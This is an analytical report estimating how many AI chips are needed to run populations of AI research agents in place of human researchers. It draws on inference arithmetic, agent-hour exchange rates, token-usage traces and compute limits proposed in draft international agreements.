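# How many chips it takes to run a population of AI research agents

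## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI companies now use AI agents for a growing share of their own research. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, start experiments and read the results. While it runs, it occupies part of a chip built for AI computation. How many of these chips would an AI research effort need to run agents in place of staff?

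The answer matters to any international agreement that restricts automated AI research. Such agreements count chips because inspectors can check hardware more easily than software or ideas. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a post in which the AI developer Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A limit on chips restrains research by agents only if its drafters know how much research agents can do with a given number of chips.

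### How an agent uses a chip

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine which token it predicts next. A forward pass is one run of tokens through all the model's layers. For each token, every parameter the model uses requires about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the number of active parameters, while storage depends on the total number.

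Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a convenient example because *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, works through what it takes to run it. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so a forward pass takes about 64 billion operations per token. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, adds more operations, and its share of the total grows with the length of the text.

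An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory attached to it. HBM capacity limits how much data the chip can hold, and HBM bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can read that data. Epoch AI's calculation uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked accelerators with 13.4 terabytes of HBM in total, or about 186 gigabytes each. At four bits per weight, Kimi K2.6's weights alone take up 500 gigabytes, which is more than two of these accelerators can hold. Models of this size run on groups of chips, so any figure for "agents per chip" is an average over a group.

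The model handles each request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes its output one token at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. Both stages use the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (the "keys" and "values" of the attention step) for every token so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs a cache of about 280 megabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens. All the agents on a group of chips can share one copy of the weights, but each agent needs its own cache.

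Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens once it has read it. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, because each step yields only one token per agent, yet the chips must read the weights again, along with each agent's cache. The GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all of Kimi K2.6's weights once takes at least about 0.9 milliseconds. A step for one agent needs only the active weights, but different agents' tokens use different parts of the model, and with more than about 100 agents the chips have to read practically all of it. Adding agents beyond that point doesn't increase the time spent reading weights, so the chip time needed per agent keeps falling as the group grows into the hundreds.

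An agent loop repeats these two stages, pausing after each round while a tool runs. The model processes its context (the instructions, the record of earlier steps and the latest tool result) and writes some reasoning and a command. A tool carries out the command, perhaps by running a program, and the result joins the context for the next turn. Inputs are therefore much longer than outputs. Epoch AI takes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens as typical of a request in agentic coding, and says long sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens. Most of each input repeats the previous one, so a server that has kept the KV cache needs to prefill only the new part. During the pause the agent writes nothing, but its cache still takes up memory unless the server moves it elsewhere or discards it.

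### From researchers to chips

Two lines of arithmetic connect a research staff to a number of chips:

Concurrent agents = researchers to match × (human working hours per year ÷ 8,760) × exchange rate

Chips = concurrent agents ÷ agents served per chip

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour of clock time, including the time it waits for tools. An agent that runs all year without stopping supplies 8,760 agent-hours. The exchange rate is the number of agent-hours needed to replace one hour of a human researcher's work. The number of agents that must be running at any moment is the number of researchers, times the hours each works in a year, times the exchange rate, divided by 8,760. If the hardware is idle for part of the year, the requirement rises in proportion.

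The number of chips needed scales directly with the number of human researchers the agents are meant to match, and that number depends on who is counted. Scher (2026) gives a range of estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The range runs from thousands of people, for the technical staff of the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company is included. Scher regards tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate. Matching a single laboratory would take fewer chips than matching the whole field.

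Working hours matter much less, changing the answer by less than a factor of two. Forty hours a week for 44 weeks is 1,760 hours, a fifth of the year. A very hard-working staff putting in 60 hours a week for 50 weeks would work 3,000 hours, about a third of the year.

The exchange rate is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what the model can do, what the work consists of and how much people still help. It can fall below one if agents work faster than people, or rise well above one if most attempts fail and several agents must try the same task. For some work it may have no finite value, because more hours will not help if the model cannot do the task at all.

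The number of agents a chip can run depends on the size of the model, the length of the agents' contexts, the number of tokens they use per hour, and the chip's memory and speed. It also depends on how long an agent can wait for each token. Epoch AI assumed that users want at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the minimum a person would find acceptable. Agents working unattended could tolerate slower output, which would let more of them run on the same hardware.

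That saving raises the exchange rate, because an agent that receives its tokens more slowly does less in an hour. A smaller model has a similar effect. More agents fit on each chip, but each may need more hours to do the same research, or may fail at it. The exchange rate and the number of agents per chip therefore have to describe the same model running at the same speed. Combining the exchange rate of a large, fast model with the number of agents per chip of a small, slow one would underestimate the chips needed.

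The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the goal is to match 1,000 researchers who each work 1,752 hours a year, or a fifth of all 8,760 hours. If the exchange rate is 5 and each chip serves 10 agents, this takes 1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 concurrent agents, and 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 chips. With an exchange rate of 1 and the same 10 agents per chip, it would take 200 agents and 20 chips. With an exchange rate of 20 and only 2 agents per chip, it would take 4,000 agents and 2,000 chips. The factors multiply, so moderate uncertainty about two of them is enough to spread the answer over two orders of magnitude.

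An inspector could use the same formula in reverse. Under the first set of assumptions, 16 chips would run 160 agents, which would do the work of 160 researchers.

### Chips for training, for agents and for experiments

The formula covers only the chips that run the agents, not those used to train the model or run the experiments that the agents start. "The compute needed for automated research" can refer to any of these uses, and the amounts may differ greatly.

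A frontier model has to be trained before the agents can start work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI study, puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs and says the same model can then run on a cluster of only a few. Barnett considers this gap especially important for models that can automate AI research, because they could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone, without anyone training another model at that scale. A project that obtains a finished model does not have to train it. The weights of the top open models are about one terabyte and are easy to copy.

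Barnett's "few" GPUs are enough to hold a model and serve some agents from it, but they may not be enough to replace a laboratory's staff. The formula is needed to calculate the size of any shortfall. A training run needs a fixed total of operations, so a developer with fewer chips can in principle take longer over it. But a population of agents needs its chips for as long as it works, and halving the chips halves the research labour it supplies each month.

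One proposed limit on chips is based on training alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. The unit measures arithmetic speed, not memory. *Article II* of a closely related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets it at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the speed of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares that much hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

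The commentary in *Article V* from If Anyone Builds It explains why the threshold is 16 chips. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level above which the treaty requires monitoring, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. Very few individuals own that many chips, and a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. The commentary gives no figure for how many agents 16 chips could run, and it relies on a separate ban to stop the research itself.

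That omission made sense because Scher and colleagues aimed to halt progress before AI systems could automate AI research. It makes less sense if the agreement comes late, and Scher now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement enters into force. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. A population of agents that fitted on a few hundred chips would exceed the 16-chip limit but still be too small for the verification methods in that paper.

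The remaining use of chips is running experiments. An agent that has devised a new training method usually has to test it, and the test needs chips of its own. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how researchers supply the ideas and code, R&D compute runs the tests, and each limits how useful the other can be. A project with chips for its agents and none for their experiments could run many agents but would have few ways to find out whether their ideas work.

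The chips that run agents and the chips that run experiments are easy to count together. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log in which AI companies would record their research jobs separately from their "internal inference", the running of models for the company's own use. Each record of internal inference would point to the research jobs it launched, and each research job to the agent that started it. Internal inference covers more than running agents, since it also includes evaluations and the practice attempts that models make during training. The public disclosure would be less detailed than the log. Its "capabilities" heading would combine training, experiments and the inference that supports them, and in one illustrative disclosure that heading takes up 64% of a company's compute.

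The figures that companies have published so far have the same problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's allocation of compute as one of three measures of progress. AI-driven research and development accounted for about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That percentage does not separate the compute used to run the agents from the compute used to run their experiments, so even someone who knows how many chips Anthropic has could not calculate the number of agents from it.

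## What counts as one researcher-equivalent

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of agent work that produces as much research as one human researcher working normal hours. If running a group of agents for a year would advance a project as much as hiring one more competent researcher, with the same chips for experiments in both cases, those agents supply one researcher-equivalent.

A researcher-equivalent is easy to confuse with three quantities that are simpler to count. A running copy is one instance of the model working at a given moment. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's runtime, regardless of the result. A completed task is a specified job that an agent has finished, and its size is usually given as the time a skilled person would need to do it. Suppose an agent works for 24 hours on a job that would take a person six hours, fails, starts again and succeeds after another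 24. That is one running copy, six agent-workdays and one completed task, but less than one day of a researcher's work. The exchange rate for this job is 48 ÷ 6 = 8 agent-hours per human hour. Headline populations such as Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers mean little unless the reader knows which of these quantities is being counted.

### What OpenAI has measured

The most detailed public data come from OpenAI. Its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of runtime for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, or about one agent running round the clock for each person at work.

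OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October average as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or nearly two agents running round the clock. At list prices, the median researcher's use would cost $2,400 a day. Use comes in bursts, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once.

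OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

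Researchers choose what to delegate, so these rates describe tasks they thought worth giving to an agent, not a random sample of research work. Their choices also change over time. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement since March.

### Why runtime is not labour

Failed attempts use as much runtime as successful ones. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would need an average of 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2, attempts per completed task. It would need 1.3 at the 79% rate for monitoring and 4 at the 25% rate for inference code. These estimates are optimistic. A model that failed because it didn't understand something will probably fail again for the same reason, and someone has to notice the failure before a second attempt can begin.

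In its September post, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. Crediting the agents with all the work on those tasks would overstate their labour. It would also mislead anyone planning a project with few experienced staff, because there would be too few people to correct the agents.

Subagents also complicate the count, because an agent can launch others to work on parts of its job. If it waits for an hour while five subagents work, the log may show six agent-hours for one hour of progress. OpenAI includes subagents in its figures for how many agents researchers run at once. eWeek, citing another outlet, says the 3.1 figure includes them too. Chip estimates should include subagents because each has its own context and uses its own tokens, even though they aren't extra researchers.

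The human side of the ratio is also loosely defined. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage data cover most but not all of the agents' work. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is therefore a measure of the agent runtime that accompanies a day of human work, not the amount that would replace it.

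### Two ways to set the exchange rate

One method compares the model's writing speed with an assumed speed of human thought, both in words per minute. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute. A model writing 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's serving calculation, produces nearly 1,600 words a minute, roughly ten times as many. If a word of model output were worth a word of human thought, one agent-hour would replace about ten human hours, an exchange rate of 0.1 agent-hours per human hour.

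The method needs only a token speed, which makes it convenient for large estimates. Its weakness is that it assumes an agent's words are worth as much as a researcher's. An agent may write thousands of words to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once, or reach the wrong one. Much expert thought isn't verbal, and the agent spends part of each hour waiting for programs to run. A rate of 0.1 is better read as an upper limit on what a model could achieve if its judgement matched a researcher's.

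The other method compares completed work. It divides the agent-hours spent on a set of tasks, including failed attempts, by the hours people would have needed for the tasks the agents completed. This accounts for quality, at least where someone can check the result. OpenAI's published success rates provide only part of the data needed, because they don't include the agent-hours spent on each task.

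Task-matching covers only work that someone has already defined. A researcher also decides which tasks are worth doing, and success rates on delegated tasks don't measure that. Results on short tasks also may not hold for long ones. An agent that does two hours' worth of human work in one hour may never complete a project that takes a person two months.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, examined this last problem in a July 2026 study. It had agents improve a piece of AI training code, then compared their gains with an estimate, based on past human work, of what people would achieve for the same money. Agents tend to do better at small budgets because they quickly find the easy improvements, but people overtake them at larger ones. METR calls the budget at which the two achieve equal gains the agent's "expenditure horizon".

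The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated how much human labour recent progress had taken by interviewing two leading contributors and having a language model estimate the effort behind each change. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors', so METR scaled them up to match. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

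METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026. Each had five days, access to 32 H100s, and up to $10,000 to spend on model use and experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains vanished when METR reran their code. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, equivalent to 22 hours of human labour. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. For comparison, METR estimated that all the human work on the speedrun took about 1,650 hours.

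These horizons are sensitive to the assumed cost of human progress. If a 1% gain costs people only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the agents, because experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, whereas the human figure left out computing costs. METR thought a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons much, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements.

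METR reported dollars rather than agent-hours, but its numbers allow a rough conversion. A five-day run is 120 agent-hours. At 16 human hours per 1% improvement, the gain by Opus 4.8 was worth 24 hours of a person's work, so it took 5 agent-hours to match one human hour. For GPT-5.5 it took 7.5. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5, mainly because the others were too brittle. Counting only the acceptable changes raises the rates to about 8 and 15. The human hours omit background thinking, which one contributor put at around 500 hours over the year, and including it would lower the rates.

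A survey at OpenAI provides another check on the exchange rate. The Rundown AI reports that the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. On a team of ten, that would leave six people. If each runs 5.7 agent-workdays a day, 34 agent-workdays replace four people's daily work, or about 9 agent-workdays per person-workday. If total runtime stays at the level for ten people, the rate is about 14. Both rates rest on answers to a hypothetical question, from people who would still be there to direct the agents. Researchers whose employer pays for the tokens may also run agents on work of little value, which makes the rate look higher than necessary.

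Both calculations suggest about 10 agent-hours per human hour for work that people have defined. A range of 1 to 20 seems reasonable for late 2026. The low end allows for newer models than those METR tested and more careful use of runtime, while the high end allows for work that resembles inference code more than monitoring. For a project that must run for months without human direction, METR's results do not establish that any number of agent-hours can replace a human hour.

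### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand researchers

The exchange rate compares one agent with one person. A large group produces less than that rate implies, because some members duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a second copy of a research result is worth almost nothing, whereas a second copy of a factory doubles output. Experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth. The steps in a training run depend on earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run finish sooner.

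Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

Economists represent this loss with an exponent. In growth models based on Charles Jones's work, the rate of progress is proportional to *L*^λ, where *L* is the number of researchers and λ is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling it makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7), and 1,000 researchers make progress about 126 times as fast as one. The value for AI research isn't settled, and Trammell describes the limits on parallel work as barely studied, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

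Human staffs suffer the same loss, so the exponent alone doesn't raise the number of agents needed to match them. That number rises if agents lose more than people do. Suppose λ is 0.7 for people and 0.6 for agents, and that each agent working alone is as productive as a person. Matching 1,000 people then takes 1,000^(0.7 ÷ 0.6), or about 3,200 agents, compared with 1,000 if the exponents were equal.

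The difference could also favour the agents. As Trammell acknowledges, new copies can start with identical weights and contexts, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. If that raised their exponent to 0.8, about 420 agents would be enough. Agents also work all hours. The formula for concurrent agents already includes this, so it shouldn't be counted again as extra labour, but continuous work does reduce the number of copies that have to coordinate. Working continuously, 200 agents replace 1,000 people at an exchange rate of 1, but at a rate of 10 it takes 2,000 agents, which removes the advantage. Continuous work also shortens a chain of reasoning that one worker must complete in order, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, but it doesn't shorten a training run in the middle of the chain.

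Trammell argues mainly that a fixed exponent is too optimistic for very large populations, because with any λ above zero, enough researchers can produce progress at any speed. Trammell instead proposes that only so much research effort can be usefully divided up and recombined at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. This ceiling is a serious objection to forecasts that involve millions of copies, but a weaker one to an attempt to match one laboratory, whose human staff already works in parallel at that scale.

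### How many people a frontier laboratory employs in research

OpenAI's September post gives runtime per workday of human labour but not the number of researchers. The best starting point is an estimate by Scher of MIRI that the leading AI companies together have thousands of technical staff. Divided among a handful of companies, that implies several hundred to a few thousand each, so 500 to 3,000 is a reasonable range, with 1,000 as a round working figure. The low end would cover mainly the people who design and interpret experiments, while the high end would cover a research organisation as broad as the one OpenAI describes, including infrastructure engineers and managers.

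A rival project would need 2,000 concurrent agents to match 1,000 researchers who work a fifth of the hours in the year, at an exchange rate of 10. The low ends of both ranges give 100 agents and the high ends give 12,000, before allowing for any difference in λ. A laboratory of 1,000 people with OpenAI's October usage would have about 1,900 agents running on average through a working day, in addition to its people.

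### Plenty of code and no one to choose the experiments

Anthropic divides building a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next. A project with enough agents to do all the coding of a 1,000-person laboratory, but no experienced researchers, can do the engineering, but it is unclear how many researcher-equivalents it has.

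Suppose choosing experiments and coding each take up half of a researcher's time, and neither can substitute for the other. If the project recruits 20 people to choose experiments full time, they can do that half of the job for 40 researchers. With enough agents to do the coding, the project does the work of 40 researchers, and the agents account for 20 of them. More chips for agents would not raise that total. If nobody chose experiments, the total would be zero however many agents the project ran.

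The limit seems less strict in real laboratories. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cautions that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's post observed that if non-coding work were a strict bottleneck taking half of researchers' time, sensible researchers would not have produced more than twice as much code. So either researchers can partly replace good judgement by trying more things, or much of the extra code has little value.

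Estimates of overall progress are consistent with both explanations. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times but the speed-up in AI progress at only about 1.15. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate, finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic also has plenty of people to choose the experiments, so its acceleration is a poor guide to that of a project with no people to choose them.

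OpenAI found in August that people still set the priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. In the NanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of its solution, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". OpenAI staff interviewed for the November post criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But this may be changing quickly. The same staff said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

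A project without good judgement of its own can also rely on other people's by applying techniques they have published. The early NanoGPT records mostly used known techniques, and METR estimates that they cost about $200 in labour for each 1% gain, compared with $2,500 for later records. Across the contest, an original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one. Coding agents could therefore be worth many researchers to a project that is catching up with published work. The project would depend on its agents' own choice of experiments once it had used up the published ideas, or if an international agreement stopped others from producing new ones.

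## How many tokens an agent uses in an hour

The exchange rate gives the number of agents a project needs. The number of chips those agents occupy depends on how many tokens each agent uses and of which kind, because the three kinds of token take very different amounts of compute.

Output tokens are the ones the model writes, including its reasoning. Fresh input is text the server has to prefill, such as a new tool result. Reused input is the earlier part of the agent's context, which the server reads from the KV cache. List prices give a rough idea of their relative costs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues), a University of Washington study of coding agents in daily use, gives Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 as $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million fresh input tokens and $0.50 per million reused input tokens. Prices include a profit margin, but their order matches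 the amount of work per token, which is highest for decode, lower for prefill and lowest for reading from the cache.

An agent that writes a few hundred tokens per step can send the model well over a hundred thousand in a single request, because each request contains the whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,750 tokens, which is close to the average growth in the Washington data. Its 70th request contains about 141,000 tokens. Together, the 70 requests contain 5.6 million input tokens, about 40 times the length of the conversation.

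### The AgentX traces

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has published detailed records of this kind of use. The firm collected them to build a test of AI hardware (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). Employees who volunteered sent their Claude Code and Codex traffic through a proxy, a server that passed each request on to Anthropic or OpenAI and recorded its length and timing. By August 2026 the proxy had logged more than 8,000 sessions, 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens, or about 180,000 tokens per request. At list prices the tokens cost over $3 million.

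The firm released a subset of 393 sessions, with the text replaced by codes that show only which parts repeat. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The median gap between one response and the next request is 3.84 seconds, mostly spent running tools. About 10% of gaps last more than a minute, and Quilici and colleagues think the agent was probably waiting for a person then. Subagents appear in 175 sessions (44%). The median session with subagents has four, and the median subagent works for 2.27 minutes.

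Almost all the input is reused. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives the example of a typical late request with a context of 236,500 tokens. The server takes 234,900 of them from the cache and prefills the other 1,600, and the model writes 390.

The subset is not a random sample of the firm's work, because it leaves out the shortest sessions and the most parallel ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, every session in it has at least 20 requests and none has more than 10 subagents running at once. The input lengths are estimates, because the proxy couldn't record the hidden reasoning or the text that Anthropic adds on its servers. The estimates closely match Anthropic's own counts at the median, with a ratio of 1.004.

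### Tokens per agent-hour

Converting these figures to an hourly rate requires a writing speed. Zhu and colleagues measured averages of 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token. At 50 tokens a second, the medians give:

Writing time per step = 444 ÷ 50 = 8.9 seconds

Total time per step = 8.9 + 3.8 = 12.7 seconds

Steps per hour = 3,600 ÷ 12.7 = about 280

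Output per hour = 280 × 444 = about 125,000 tokens

Input per hour = 280 × 142,000 = about 40 million tokens, nearly all reused

This calculation treats every step as a median step, so it greatly overstates how busy the agent is. An hour's total depends on the average step, and a few very slow steps can raise the average far above the median. If nine tool calls take 4 seconds each and the tenth takes five minutes, the median is 4 seconds and the average is about 34.

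The Washington data show how large the error can be. The median step has 4.9 seconds of writing and 0.1 seconds of tool use, which implies 720 steps an hour. But Zhu and colleagues also report a total of 357,161 steps in 2,783 hours of response time, which excludes the time agents spent waiting for their users' next message. That is 128 steps an hour, less than a fifth of the rate the medians imply.

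Dividing the other totals by the same 2,783 hours gives hourly rates without assuming a typical step. The average agent wrote 67,000 tokens an hour and took in 840,000 tokens of fresh input and 18.9 million of reused input. A larger release from the same group, on the website of SyFI's *TraceLab*, covers 665,453 steps up to July 2026. Its generation and tool times total about 5,000 hours, which gives hourly rates of 78,000 output tokens, 1 million fresh input tokens and 21.9 million reused input tokens. The true rates could be a little higher, because those hours may count some time twice where tools ran in parallel.

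The AgentX data allow only part of the same correction. SemiAnalysis' *cc-traces-weka-061526* (2026) gives totals for an earlier build of the subset, with 233 sessions. The averages per request are 207,000 input tokens and 980 output tokens, with the output average more than twice the median. There is no matching average for the gap, but if we use the average tool time of 16.8 seconds per step from the Washington data, a step takes 36 seconds and the agent completes 99 an hour. At that rate it takes in 20.5 million tokens an hour and writes 97,000. The two groups of users worked independently, and their averages agree far better than their medians do.

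A reasonable estimate is therefore that an agent uses 80,000 output tokens, 1 million fresh input tokens and 20 million reused input tokens in an hour. The output averages 22 tokens a second, but the model writes about twice as fast when it is active.

### Time spent waiting for tools

The difference comes from waiting for tools. In the Washington data, tools account for 59.8% of response time and the model's writing for 41.0%, with a slight overlap. Most tool calls finish almost at once, but the 4% that last longer than a minute account for 85% of tool time.

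Some of this waiting is for people. An agent may need a user's permission to run a command, and Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions. Codex logs how long each tool ran, and about 19% of its measured tool time fell outside the tool's execution. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain part of this. Agents working without supervision would not have these delays, so they would use somewhat more tokens per hour.

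The most an agent could write at 50 tokens a second, if it never waited for anything, is 180,000 tokens an hour, a little over twice the working figure. Faster chips raise this ceiling but do little to shorten the waiting. OpenAI sells a fast mode that makes its GPT-5.6 Sol model write up to 2.5 times as quickly. For the average step in the Washington data, the full speedup would cut writing time from 11.5 seconds to 4.6 but leave 16.8 seconds of tool time, so the agent would complete only about 30% more steps in an hour.

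### A fleet of 100 agents

Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source assistant OpenClaw, published a bill that provides a check at larger scale. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that his three-person team ran about 100 Codex agents for 30 days. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, mainly with GPT-5.5.

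If all 100 agents ran continuously, they worked 72,000 agent-hours in the month, and each averaged about 106 requests and 8.4 million tokens an hour. The request rate is not far below the Washington average, but the token count is less than half the working figure because the requests were shorter, at 79,000 tokens each. They may have been shorter because reviewing a change or checking a bug report is a small job that can start from a short context. The agents may also have been idle for part of the month. If they were busy half the time, each agent used about 17 million tokens per busy hour.

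| Data | Steps per hour | Output tokens per hour | Input tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilici and colleagues, medians | 280 | 125,000 | 40 million |
| SemiAnalysis, averages with borrowed tool time | 99 | 97,000 | 20.5 million |
| Zhu and colleagues, totals | 128 | 67,000 | 19.7 million |
| SyFI, totals | 133 | 78,000 | 22.9 million |
| The Next Web, Steinberger's agents | 106 | Not published | 8.4 million, including output |

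The bill came to $1,305,088.81, or about $18 per agent-hour, because the agents ran in Codex's fast mode, which costs more but responds faster. Steinberger estimated that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it. That estimate looks low, because 603 billion tokens would cost $300,000 at GPT-5.5's list price even if all of them were reused input from the cache. Either cheaper models did some of the work or the true cost would have been higher. The price of a token can vary about fourfold with the speed of service, so anyone who infers token use from spending needs to know which speed the customer paid for.

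### What company allowances buy

The Washington agents would have cost $40,400 at list prices, or $14.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, running one agent continuously costs a little over $10,000 a month. Most companies allow their staff much less. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports a cap of $1,500 a month per employee at Uber, which pays for about 100 agent-hours, and budgets of about $2,000 at Stripe and Workday. It also cites Anthropic's figure for the average developer who uses Claude Code, $150 to $250 a month, which pays for 10 to 17 agent-hours. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its engineers more, $300 a day, which is enough to run one agent for about 21 hours.

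Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 24 million per person per day, slightly more than one agent uses in an hour. The heaviest user used 280 billion tokens, the same as 18 or 19 agents running continuously at the working rate. These totals overstate how much agent labour Meta found useful, because an internal leaderboard ranked employees by token use, and Huang and colleagues report that some set agents to work for hours just to climb it.

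Epoch AI converted the Meta figure to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day by assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. The ratio is nearly 300 to 1 in the Washington data and over 200 to 1 in the earlier AgentX build. If Meta's ratio were also 300 to 1, each employee would have generated only about 80,000 output tokens a day. Estimating output from total tokens with a ratio suited to short requests can overstate it by a factor of ten.

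OpenAI's researchers seem to use more expensive agent-hours. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day and the 90th percentile over $7,000, according to OpenAI. Dividing the median by the 24.8 agent-hours that accompanied each day of human labour gives at least $24 per agent-hour. The October figures, $2,400 and 45.6 agent-hours, give $53. Both estimates are crude because they divide a median by an average. If a few researchers account for much of the spending, the true cost per hour is higher. OpenAI's newest models may have higher prices, or its agents may use more tokens per hour than the ones in the public data. The published figures aren't detailed enough to tell which.

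### What raises or lowers the rate

Longer reasoning raises output per hour less than proportionally, because each step takes longer and agents complete fewer of them. Reasoning already makes up about 41% of what Codex writes in the Washington data. If agents wrote twice as much at every step, then with average step times, output per hour would rise by about 40% and input per hour would fall by about 30%, shifting the load on the chips from reading contexts to writing.

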